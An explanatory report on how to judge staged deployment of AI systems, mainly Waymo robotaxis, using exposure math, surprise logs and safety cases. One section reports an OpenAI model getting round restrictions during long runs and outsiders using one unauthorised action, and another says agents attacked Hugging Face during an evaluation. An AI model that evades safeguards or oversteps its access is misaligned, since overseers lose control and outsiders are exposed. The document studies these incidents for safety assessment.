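Refusing to deploy a system makes sense when one failure could do widespread and irreversible harm and the existing arrangement is tolerable. Refusing does more harm when the existing arrangement kills people, as human driving does. It also produces no new evidence, so whoever refuses should specify what evidence would change the decision.

If the dangerous conditions are easy to recognise and avoid, restricting the system to a narrower use may be enough. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars sold to millions of people for any public road with a self-driving truck in an open-pit mine. The mine's operator controls the surroundings and has little reason to keep changing the software, so evidence from the mine stays valid for longer. Waymo has a milder restriction of this kind, since its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance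 (Quartz, 2026), but those roads can still flood.

A system that gives advice or makes separate decisions can run on real inputs alongside the existing process, while the operator records its answers without acting on them. Solozobov describes this as standard practice among large payment processors, though one without known error rates. Running the system this way works well when outcomes arrive late, because nobody depends on it during the wait.

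Silent running reveals only some of the mistakes. Suppose a lender runs a new credit model beside its old one, which still makes the decisions. If the old model accepts an applicant whom the new one would reject, the lender makes the loan and eventually learns which model was right. But if the old model rejects an applicant whom the new one would accept, no loan is made, so the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender therefore learns least about the extra risks that the new model would take. To learn more, it could make a small random sample of the loans that only the new model would approve, and accept any losses. Silent running is less useful for driving, because the silent system would soon have put the car somewhere else, and the recorded traffic would no longer apply.

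Human supervision works if the supervisor has enough time and independent information to disagree with the system. A doctor who can examine the patient before acting on a sepsis alert may have both. A driver supervising an automated car often has neither the time nor the attention. Supervision is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Koopman and Widen cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off. An assessor should therefore count a human supervisor as a safeguard only after measuring how many errors the supervisor catches.

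Staged release suits a system whose individual failures are tolerable, show up quickly and can be stopped by withdrawing it. It adds a test of the whole system in real use, which the other evidence lacks, but it exposes people to faults the company hasn't found yet. Each stage should be small enough for the fallback to cope if every unit needs help at once.

### Calculating the size of each stage

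The survival formula gives a simple schedule. After t₀ demands without a failure, an observer who began with almost no knowledge of the system expects at least one failure in the next t demands with probability

t/(t₀ + t)

Suppose the company and the city agree that this probability may not exceed 10% in any stage. Then t can be at most t₀/9. A service with 10,000 clean trips may make 1,111 more, and if those are clean too, the next stage may have 1,235. Total exposure grows by a factor of 10/9 each time. To get from 10,000 clean trips to 1 million, it has to grow a hundredfold:

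(10/9)ⁿ = 100

n = ln 100 / ln(10/9) ≈ 43.7

The company needs 44 stages under the 10% cap but only 7 under a 50% cap, which lets each stage double the total. If outcomes take a month to arrive, the waiting alone takes more than three and a half years under the 10% cap and seven months under the 50% cap.

A cap on each stage doesn't cap the risk of the whole programme. By the same formula, the chance of getting from 10,000 trips to 1 million without any failure is 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%, under either schedule. Smaller stages give the company more chances to stop and examine the results. Under the 10% cap, every stage has fewer than 100,000 trips, whereas the last stage under the 50% cap has 360,000. This difference in size matters a lot if a fault is discovered only when someone reviews the stage.

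### Using prior evidence to take larger steps

The 99% chance of failure comes from assuming that the observer knows almost nothing, but a developer usually knows more. Bishop and colleagues use this knowledge in a method they call "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor states one belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never cause a mishap. The assessor then makes the least favourable assumption about everything else, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference.

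Suppose the assessor gives the system an 80% chance of being free of such faults, and it has completed 10,000 trips without a mishap. If it does have faults, the least favourable failure rate for the next 30,000 trips is about one in 20,000. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next stage. A system with this rate had about a 60% chance of completing the first 10,000 trips, so Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the system is fault-free to

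0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87

If the system is faulty, its chance of completing 30,000 more trips cleanly is 0.6³, or about 0.22. The overall chance of a clean stage is then 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.22, or about 90%. The company can make three times as many trips as before and stay at the 10% cap.

The same multiple applies at every stage because the calculation always uses the original belief and the whole clean record. The next table shows how the schedule depends on the belief. The multiples are from Bishop and colleagues, except the one in the first row, which follows from the same calculation.

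| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Size of next stage relative to all past exposure | Stages from 10,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | One ninth | 44 |
| 26% | One fifth | 26 |
| 52% | Half | 12 |
| 67% | Equal | 7 |
| 80% | 3 times | 4 |
| 86% | 10 times | 2 |

Prior evidence also lowers the risk of the whole programme. If there is an 80% chance that the system never fails, the chance of a mishap in the first 1 million trips can't exceed 20%.

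A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure faster. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run in a restricted environment for two years without a mishap. The assessor has 92% prior confidence and wants 95% confidence in the next stage. These figures allow five times the past exposure, so the same five vehicles could run for another ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the permitted exposure will run out in about ten months, although further operation without a mishap will extend the limit. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the time remaining from falling below about 15 months.

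It is hard to justify 80% confidence that a complex learned system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine, but not for a car on public roads. For the car, they assume only that the accident rate is probably below a very low limit. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. After one test car runs for a month without an accident, the company can run three cars for a month, and then nine. Treating a car within the limit as free of dangerous faults works only for about the first 100 car-months, because after that even such a car would add noticeably to the risk.

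The software and the conditions of use must also stay the same, or the company must show that any change leaves the system no less safe. The trips have to represent future trips, which is difficult with a single test car. A single mishap also removes all confidence gained so far. The researchers accept this for early operation, when an accident would be a strong warning. But a system with an acceptable failure rate of one in a million still has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 100,000 demands, and their method can't yet distinguish an unlucky early failure from a sign that the system is unsafe.

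Koopman rejects this approach in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that relying on clean miles, phased releases or a belief that the system is "probably perfect" exposes road users to undue risk. He would make expansion depend on the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe. His objection is strong if the prior is only a guess, since an optimistic company could choose 86% and reach a million trips in two steps. If the prior is well supported, the two approaches differ less, because the evidence for it has to come from something like a safety case. The company should have to defend that evidence again before each stage, even if nothing has gone wrong.

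### What limited use revealed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited, monitored internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. The model was trained to work on hard problems for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Safeguards that checked one action at a time could approve every step but miss what the steps would achieve together.

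Tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour because they end too soon. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes an unauthorised action on average once in 100,000 steps. A hundred tests of 50 steps each would have a 5% chance of revealing this, while a hundred tests of 5,000 steps each would have a 99% chance. The actual problem was probably worse than a constant rate suggests, because a model that keeps looking for a way around a restriction becomes more likely to find one.

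OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

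OpenAI doesn't say how many runs or failures there were, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The replay is good evidence about situations that had already caused trouble, but weaker evidence about new ones. Although access was limited, outsiders saw and used the result of one unauthorised action before OpenAI could reverse it. For an agent connected to the internet, each stage of deployment therefore has to limit what a run can reach as well as how many people can start a run.

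## Recording surprises and checking that fixes work

OpenAI could build new tests from its model's failures because it had monitored the runs in which they happened. An operator that expands a service in stages needs similar records of surprises (situations or failures that the safety analysis had not listed) and of the ordinary use around them. With good records, the operator can estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up and check whether a repair has worked.

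### Keeping a surprise log

Reliability engineers use a routine called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), in which staff report each failure, look for its cause, make a repair and check the result. Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI systems, but warn that incident reports rarely include how much the system was used. Engineers can still use these reports to sort failures by cause, but they can't calculate a failure rate without usage data.

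Each log entry should give the time, place, software version and conditions. It should also record the assumptions made in the safety analysis, whether the system detected anything unusual, what the system and its fallback did, and how much harm they caused or could easily have caused. For an AI agent, Pan and colleagues would add the tools it used, the contents of its memory and the checks on its permissions. They count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair, so the log should also show which version first included each repair.

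The developers shouldn't classify the entries alone, because they have an interest in the answer. It's better to have two people classify each entry separately, without knowing whether the system already had the fix, and a third settle disagreements. They should record the situation and the cause in separate columns, since the same situation can lead to failure for several reasons.

Outsiders can classify some failures themselves. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out likely violations from the video, a contractor's staff screen them, and the district's police decide which ones deserve a citation, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

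This process still misses events. The first known event caused by Waymo's school-bus defect led to no citation, and Waymo's own monitoring found it. But an assessor can use two independent sources to help estimate how many events both missed. If the company finds 20 events, the district finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the company has found two-thirds of the district's events. If it also found two-thirds of all events, there were 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both sources missed five. The true number is probably higher if both sources tend to miss the same events.

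The log should also include near misses. Every known case of Waymo's school-bus defect was a near miss, since the company reported no collisions from it, but Waymo still recalled the software. Before the service starts, the operator should define near misses by something measurable, such as another driver having to brake hard. It should count them separately from accidents. Near misses provide more data than accidents, but the ratio between the two may be different for a new kind of event. Staff should also log cases in which a remote operator or another driver prevented harm.

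To turn the entries into rates, the operator has to count every encounter with each type of situation, including the uneventful ones. For school buses, this means counting every stopped bus the cars met. If the car's own software does the counting, a bus that it fails to recognise will be missing from both the failures and the encounters, so staff should also check a random sample of video. Pan and colleagues note that failures in field data often cluster. When seven cars enter lanes under construction on one day, the assessor may have learned about one situation rather than seven.

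Exposure, such as miles driven, can also suggest that incident records are incomplete. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a single incident (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

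### Estimating how much is still unseen

Suppose the robotaxi company labels each of 20,000 trips with one type of situation, and 30 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip will be of a type not yet in the log is

types seen once / all observations = 30/20,000 = 0.15%

The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. To see why it works, imagine removing one trip at random from the log and treating it as the next trip. Its type will be missing from the other 19,999 trips only if it appeared exactly once in the full log, and the chance of picking such a trip is 30 in 20,000.

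If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in N trips is Σ N · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by N gives the chance that, after N − 1 trips, the next trip is of a new type. This is almost the same as the chance after N trips.

At half a million trips a week, 0.15% is about 750 trips. The standard error of the 0.15% estimate depends on how many types appeared once or twice. If ten types appeared twice, it is about √(30 + 2 × 10)/20,000, or 0.035%, so the true chance could plausibly be between 0.08% and 0.22%.

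The estimate assumes that trips are independent, that the next trip comes from the same conditions as the logged ones, and that staff have classified every trip correctly. A large event can break the first assumption. For example, a log of the San Francisco blackout that counted each junction separately would contain thousands of dark traffic signals, making city-wide outages look familiar even though Waymo had experienced only one. Counting events or days instead avoids this problem but leaves a much smaller sample.

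The choice of categories can greatly change the estimate. If the only types are "wet" and "dry", both will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If every combination of street, minute and weather is a separate type, each trip will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. Smaller changes also affect it. If 12 of the 30 types seen once are different animals on the road, and the staff merge them into an existing class for animals, only 18 remain and the estimate falls to 0.09%. Merging makes sense if the car would treat a goose and a pig the same way. The company should settle such rules before reading the log, and report the estimate for both a coarser and a finer set of categories.

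The 0.15% estimate is useful for planning because it suggests how often the detector and fallback will have to deal with something unfamiliar while conditions stay the same. It isn't a failure rate, since a new type of situation may be harmless. It also doesn't measure severity, because a marching band and a collapsed bridge would each count as one type. It can't replace the share q in the earlier bound for untested demands, since q covers only conditions that the test excluded. If the world changes, the old log can't be used to estimate how much is new.

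### When rare hazards are numerous

The company could repair the fault behind each surprise. Koopman has argued that this improves safety only slowly if there are enough rare hazards.

Some invented numbers show why. Two robotaxi services each have 100 failures per million trips from hazards that nobody listed. In the first service, ten hazards each cause a failure once in 100,000 trips. In the second, 10,000 hazards each cause one once in 100 million trips. Both companies repair each hazard perfectly after its first failure. If each hazard causes a failure with probability p per trip, the earlier formula for random testing gives an expected failure rate after t trips of

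number of hazards × p × (1 − p)ᵗ

| Trips so far | Failures per million trips with ten hazards | Failures per million trips with 10,000 hazards | Repairs made to the 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 99.9 | 10 |
| 1 million | Less than 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 million | Practically none | 90 | 950 |
| 100 million | Practically none | 37 | 6,300 |

At half a million trips a week, the first company removes 63% of its failures in less than two days, with about six repairs. The second needs almost four years and 6,300 repairs to do the same. The very rare faults that Adams found in IBM software suggest that the second case is plausible.

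The argument is weaker if one repair can remove many hazards. Training a car on one flooded road may improve how it handles others, and a rule to slow down for anything it can't identify might cover thousands of hazards. But real repairs can also fail or introduce new faults, which the table leaves out.

A company could test the argument with a good surprise log. The number of first-time failures per million trips should fall quickly if there are few hazards and stay almost flat for a long time if there are many. Repeat failures also help distinguish the two cases. Without any repairs, each of the ten hazards in the example would cause about ten failures in a million trips, while about 99 of the 10,000 hazards would cause one failure each and perhaps one would cause two. So if almost every failure is of a type seen only once, there are probably many more types that haven't occurred yet.

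The company would also have to check whether fixing one type of failure reduces related types that nobody has worked on. All this requires fixed categories and a count of trips for each software version. Public crash reports aren't enough, since they leave out surprises that didn't end in a crash.

### How many clean encounters a fix needs

Suppose a car fails once in every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the company releases a repair. Even if the repair changed nothing, the car would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through the next 1,000 encounters without failing. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%.

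Those 3,000 clean encounters are evidence that the repair lowered the failure rate, but not that it removed the fault. If the repair only halved the rate, 3,000 clean encounters would still happen 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is now below one in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 clean encounters.

The calculation also treats the old failure rate as known, when the company has usually estimated it from a handful of failures. Suppose there were k failures in n encounters before the repair and none in m encounters after it. If nothing had changed, each failure could equally well have fallen anywhere among the n + m encounters, so the chance that all of them came before the repair is

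(n/(n + m))ᵏ

With five failures in 5,000 encounters, the company needs about 4,100 clean encounters to bring this down to 5%. With one failure in 1,000 encounters, it needs 19,000.

Bad luck can make a useless repair look effective. Companies tend to investigate after an unusual run of failures, and part of that run may be chance. If a company estimates the failure rate before the repair from that run alone, the rate will probably fall afterwards even if the repair does nothing. The company should instead estimate it from the whole period between releasing the faulty version and repairing it.

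During a gradual release, cars with and without the fix can be compared on the same days and in the same places. This comparison is fairer, and it also accounts for school holidays and changes in the weather. Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus fix to every car, which is too short to learn much about a failure this rare, but a slower release would have left the faulty software on the road for longer.

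### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in October 2025, while investigating why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall two weeks later, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's copy of the filing.

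The fix was meant to stop a car from driving on because it seemed to be blocking the bus. But that fault may not have explained all the incidents. Waymo traced it to software that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Austin counted violations from the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's schools counted them from May, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Any incidents from those months probably had another cause.

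The violations continued. In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of testing with two cars. The district's head of transportation told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. Waymo described the session as joint data collection on light patterns and conditions, and it was too short to check a fix anyway. Even if each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the resulting 240 approaches would have had only a 21% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 1,000 approaches.

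By 12 January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations since August. On the reading most favourable to the fix, 20 happened in the about 13 school weeks before the release was complete, and four in the about five school weeks after it. If the rate hadn't changed, a split at least this favourable would happen about one time in six. Austin's early figures therefore can't show whether the fix helped, although they do show that it didn't prevent every violation.

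The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus and then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Classifying failures only by outcome would count this as the old fault returning, while counting only failures caused by the recalled software fault would leave it out. The fix has to pass a check on outcomes because passengers and schoolchildren need the whole service to work, but engineers also need to know the causes to decide what to repair next.

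Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and human drivers do this often. Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 citations, compared with Waymo's 24. But an assistant chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation. Waymo's cars share software, so in that sense the fleet is one driver with 24 citations, although it meets far more buses than any person does. A fair comparison needs violations per stopped bus for both groups.

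On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to assess whether the fix was adequate and find what caused later incidents. The agency reports that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

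The failure rate could have fallen even if most of the incidents came after the fix. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, but almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles. Suppose the cars passed 40 out of 20,000 stopped buses before the fix and 60 out of 200,000 after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate fell from one in 500 to about one in 3,300. NHTSA's summary gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of encounters, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

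Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The company had linked 12 citations to the original fault over seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query, so the absence of citations is encouraging and unlikely to be luck alone.

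But the cars may have met fewer buses, or the police may have cited fewer violations. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, and the company could have reduced its citations by avoiding bus routes at those times. According to Blad, Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station in January that the company's cars met thousands of school buses a week. Weekly counts of those encounters, with a record of every illegal pass and the software version in use, would allow a proper check of whether the fixes worked. If the last citation came in March, later changes probably contributed more to the improvement than the fix in the December recall did.

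### The recalls of November 2026

Waymo's record on closed freeway lanes also shows how hard it is to confirm that a fix works. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began sending out new software on 16 June, and started to resume freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's copy of that recall report.

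On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the filing covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had no finished remedy this time and stopped driving on freeways nationwide. California had already barred it from freeways in the state.

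The three sets of incidents could count as one type of situation or as several. A car that misses a sign and a car that drives between cones may need different repairs, but both end up among construction workers. If Waymo puts all closed lanes in one category, it will record a repair that didn't last. If it uses narrower categories, it may record a series of new surprises, each repaired once, which would look more like Koopman's long list of rare hazards. Waymo attributed the latest incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times, but that doesn't settle whether they belong in the same category as the earlier ones.

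The restriction also made the June repair harder to check. While the cars stayed off freeways, they couldn't build a record of handling closed lanes there safely, so Waymo had to rely on other tests until service resumed. Returning in small steps, starting with roads where Waymo already knew about the closures, would have limited the risk while the company gathered evidence.

The second recall filed on 19 November concerns police hand signals. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filing describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped as instructed, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Waymo called both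 recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement to Engadget, reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

If that crash was the only failure of its kind, the cars would need 19 times as many clean encounters after the update as they had before it to show an improvement with 95% confidence. Cars seldom lose sight of an officer who has just stopped them, so this could take years. Meanwhile, Waymo could stage the scene hundreds of times on a closed track and vary how long the officer is out of sight. It could also test other instructions that still apply when hidden from view, such as a road worker's stop sign or a school bus's stop arm behind a passing lorry, because the same weakness might cause failures there that nobody has logged yet.

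## Assembling evidence that a regulator can judge

California has barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company will presumably ask to return. It could send the regulator crash rates, track tests and a log of repairs, but the regulator would still have to work out whether they show that the system is acceptable. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such cases, while the debate about applying them to the most powerful AI models is new.

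### How an assurance case works

The case begins with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. An argument breaks it into smaller claims and explains why the original claim follows if they are all true. Evidence, such as a test result or a log, supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a specific reason why one of these steps might be wrong, and the developer has to answer it or clearly mark it as unresolved.

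Test results alone are not enough evidence if the harm must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers of conventional critical systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of the design. Because they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, they advise developers to trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler, well-understood components. This works only partly for cars, because a guard that has to recognise other vehicles will usually need machine learning itself.

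Suppose a water main bursts under a fast road on a dry day. If nobody at the company has thought of burst mains, the case can't contain a branch about them. It needs a branch about unlisted conditions in general, which might start from this claim:

> In the next stage of deployment, road conditions missing from the company's list will cause harm on fewer than one trip in 10,000.

The argument divides the risk into how often such conditions occur, how often the detector misses them, and how often harm follows. For evidence, the company can use the invented figures from the earlier examples. Its surprise log suggests that at most about 0.22% of trips meet a new type of situation. The detector misses 20% of these, and a tenth of the missed cases cause harm. The fallback fails in 1% of the rest. The estimated risk is

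0.0022 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006

or 6 trips in 100,000, which is within the limit of 10.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters. The company tested its detector on floods after storms, and water from a burst main in bright sunshine may look different, so the true miss rate could be higher than 20%. The claim still holds if the detector misses at most about 39% of new conditions. To address the doubt, the company could test the detector on ten kinds of condition withheld from training. If it catches all ten, the estimated risk is about 7 in 100,000, using the earlier 26% bound for new kinds. That is still within the limit, provided that future unforeseen conditions resemble the withheld kinds and no one kind is much more common than the others.

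The reviewer also notices that the fallback's 1% failure rate comes from ordinary days. A burst main on a busy route could stop dozens of cars at once. If the fallback then failed half the time, the risk during the event would be about 87 in 100,000, nearly nine times the limit. To answer this defeater, the company has to change the service rather than reword its argument. It could, for instance, keep the number of cars in each district low enough for its remote staff to help all of them.

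Such a defeater is easy to miss if the case covers only the car. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious accidents come from components that each work as specified but interact in ways nobody expected, often because the analysts drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The queue of requests in the San Francisco blackout was a failure of this kind. A useful case for a robotaxi service therefore has to include the remote operators, their telephones and the emergency hotline.

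### What a regulator needs besides a test score

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first hospital randomized its introduction of the model so that it could compare results with and without it. It also records every case in which a doctor overrules the model, watches for changes in the model's errors and keeps records that an outsider can check. Only this hospital can properly defend its decision to keep using the model, because the second has nothing but the accuracy figure.

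They recommend deciding how much confidence a decision requires before looking at the evidence. They don't provide a way to calculate that confidence, so a regulator needs a more concrete list. For a robotaxi service, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Who can produce it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed conditions, with their frequencies | The developer, with checks against weather, traffic and power-cut records | Leave out a hard condition or understate how common it is |
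| Results for each condition, with the number of tests | The developer, with a sample repeated by an outside laboratory | Merge a hard condition with an easy one |
| Estimate of what remains unseen | The developer, with a statistician recalculating it from the raw log | Choose categories so broad that nothing looks new |
| Stress results | Outside testers who choose their own tests | Train on the tests in advance, or report only the ones passed |
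| Fallback capacity when many cars need help at once | The operator and emergency services, in a joint drill | Bring in extra staff on the day of the drill |
| Exposure limits | The regulator, using trip logs to check compliance | Count trips when the risk depends on hours or miles |
| Incident data, with the amount of use | The operator, police, hospitals and passengers | Define incidents narrowly, or publish counts without mileage |
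| Triggers that make old evidence expire | The developer and regulator, before release | Split a large update into several small ones |

The developer holds most of this evidence, so for each item the regulator should find at least one source that the developer doesn't control. This is fairly easy for power cuts and much harder for the surprise log. A regulator could ask for a random sample of trip videos, have its own staff classify them, and see whether they find types of situation missing from the company's list.

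Pan and colleagues recommend a written "reliability case" whose evidence expires when the model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change. For a robotaxi, the expiry triggers should also include changes outside the software, such as a new city, a much larger fleet or more surprises than predicted from the log. Like the claimed conditions, these triggers are best settled before anyone sees the results.

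A rule about when to repeat tests should compare each update with the last version that an assessor examined, rather than with the previous release. Suppose a company must repeat its tests after any update that changes the car's behaviour in more than 5% of test scenes. If the rule compares each update only with the one before it, the company could release ten updates that each change 1% and never repeat the tests, even though the car might now behave differently in up to 10% of scenes.

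### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that lenders use to judge people's creditworthiness. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 72 requires a plan for collecting performance data after release. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. These duties don't apply directly to robotaxis, since the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

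Article 9 starts from risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". A condition that nobody could reasonably have foreseen enters the analysis only through data collected under Article 72, after the system is in use. The Act doesn't limit how many people a provider may expose in the meantime.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses unforeseen situations more directly. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when the software misjudges what a sensor detects. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* notes that the standard also calls for activities after the vehicle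 enters service.

The standard lets developers decide how to show that few unknown hazards remain. If Koopman is right that rare hazards are very numerous, finding hundreds of them would hardly reduce the remaining risk.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the main car-safety standards to AI components inside the vehicle. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future changes to its software and the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

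The next table compares these instruments with the list of evidence. ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so for them "requires" means what a company must do if it claims to follow the standard.

| Instrument | Requires | Encourages or leaves open | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 72 | Intended use, tests against preset thresholds, resilience to faults, data collection after release | Backup and fail-safe plans, which it names as one way to achieve robustness | Frequency of each condition, estimate of the unseen, exposure limits |
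| ISO 21448 | Conditions of use, tests of known hazardous scenarios, an argument about unknown ones, monitoring in service | How to estimate the unseen | Capacity of a shared fallback, limits on fleet size |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for stated conditions, measurements in use that could prove it wrong, independent assessment, updates after changes | Many stress tests, which a developer may skip if it gives reasons | An acceptable failure rate, a schedule for expanding the fleet |
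| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for the AI components, including their data and their performance in service | Choice of tests and metrics | Anything outside the vehicle, such as remote staff |
| FDA change plans | Planned changes, a test for each, an assessment of their effects | Monitoring in use, and having a plan at all | Estimate of the unseen, fallback capacity, changes in the hospital rather than the device |

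None of them specifically requires a company to show that its fallback works when many units need help at once. A thorough UL 4600 case might well cover this, but only if the developer or assessor thinks of it. After the San Francisco blackout, this seems the most urgent gap for a robotaxi regulator to fill. Testing the fallback in a drill costs far less than driving another hundred million miles.

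Illinois's audit law covers who checks the developer, but not what the evidence must contain. Compulsory audits make it harder for developers to avoid awkward questions, but without a list of required evidence, an auditor may check only that the developer followed its own procedures.

### Safety cases for training runs

Developers of the most powerful AI models have recently started to use the language of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability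 brings new and complex behaviour.

This demand comes much earlier than a robotaxi permit, which covers a finished product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had used the model, so a review just before release would have come too late. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use. They include tamper-proof records of what agents did, which would make the incident data harder to manipulate.

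The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further elements, including written dissents in which staff explain how the plan could go wrong, which would give defeaters a formal place in the process. He also objects, sensibly, that an attempt to break the rules should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A robotaxi operator would log such an event as a near miss. The blogger doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

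OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced on 18 November that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Frontier models now train without live internet access. The post states that the company's safety advisory group "may" review the decisions, but does not require it to.

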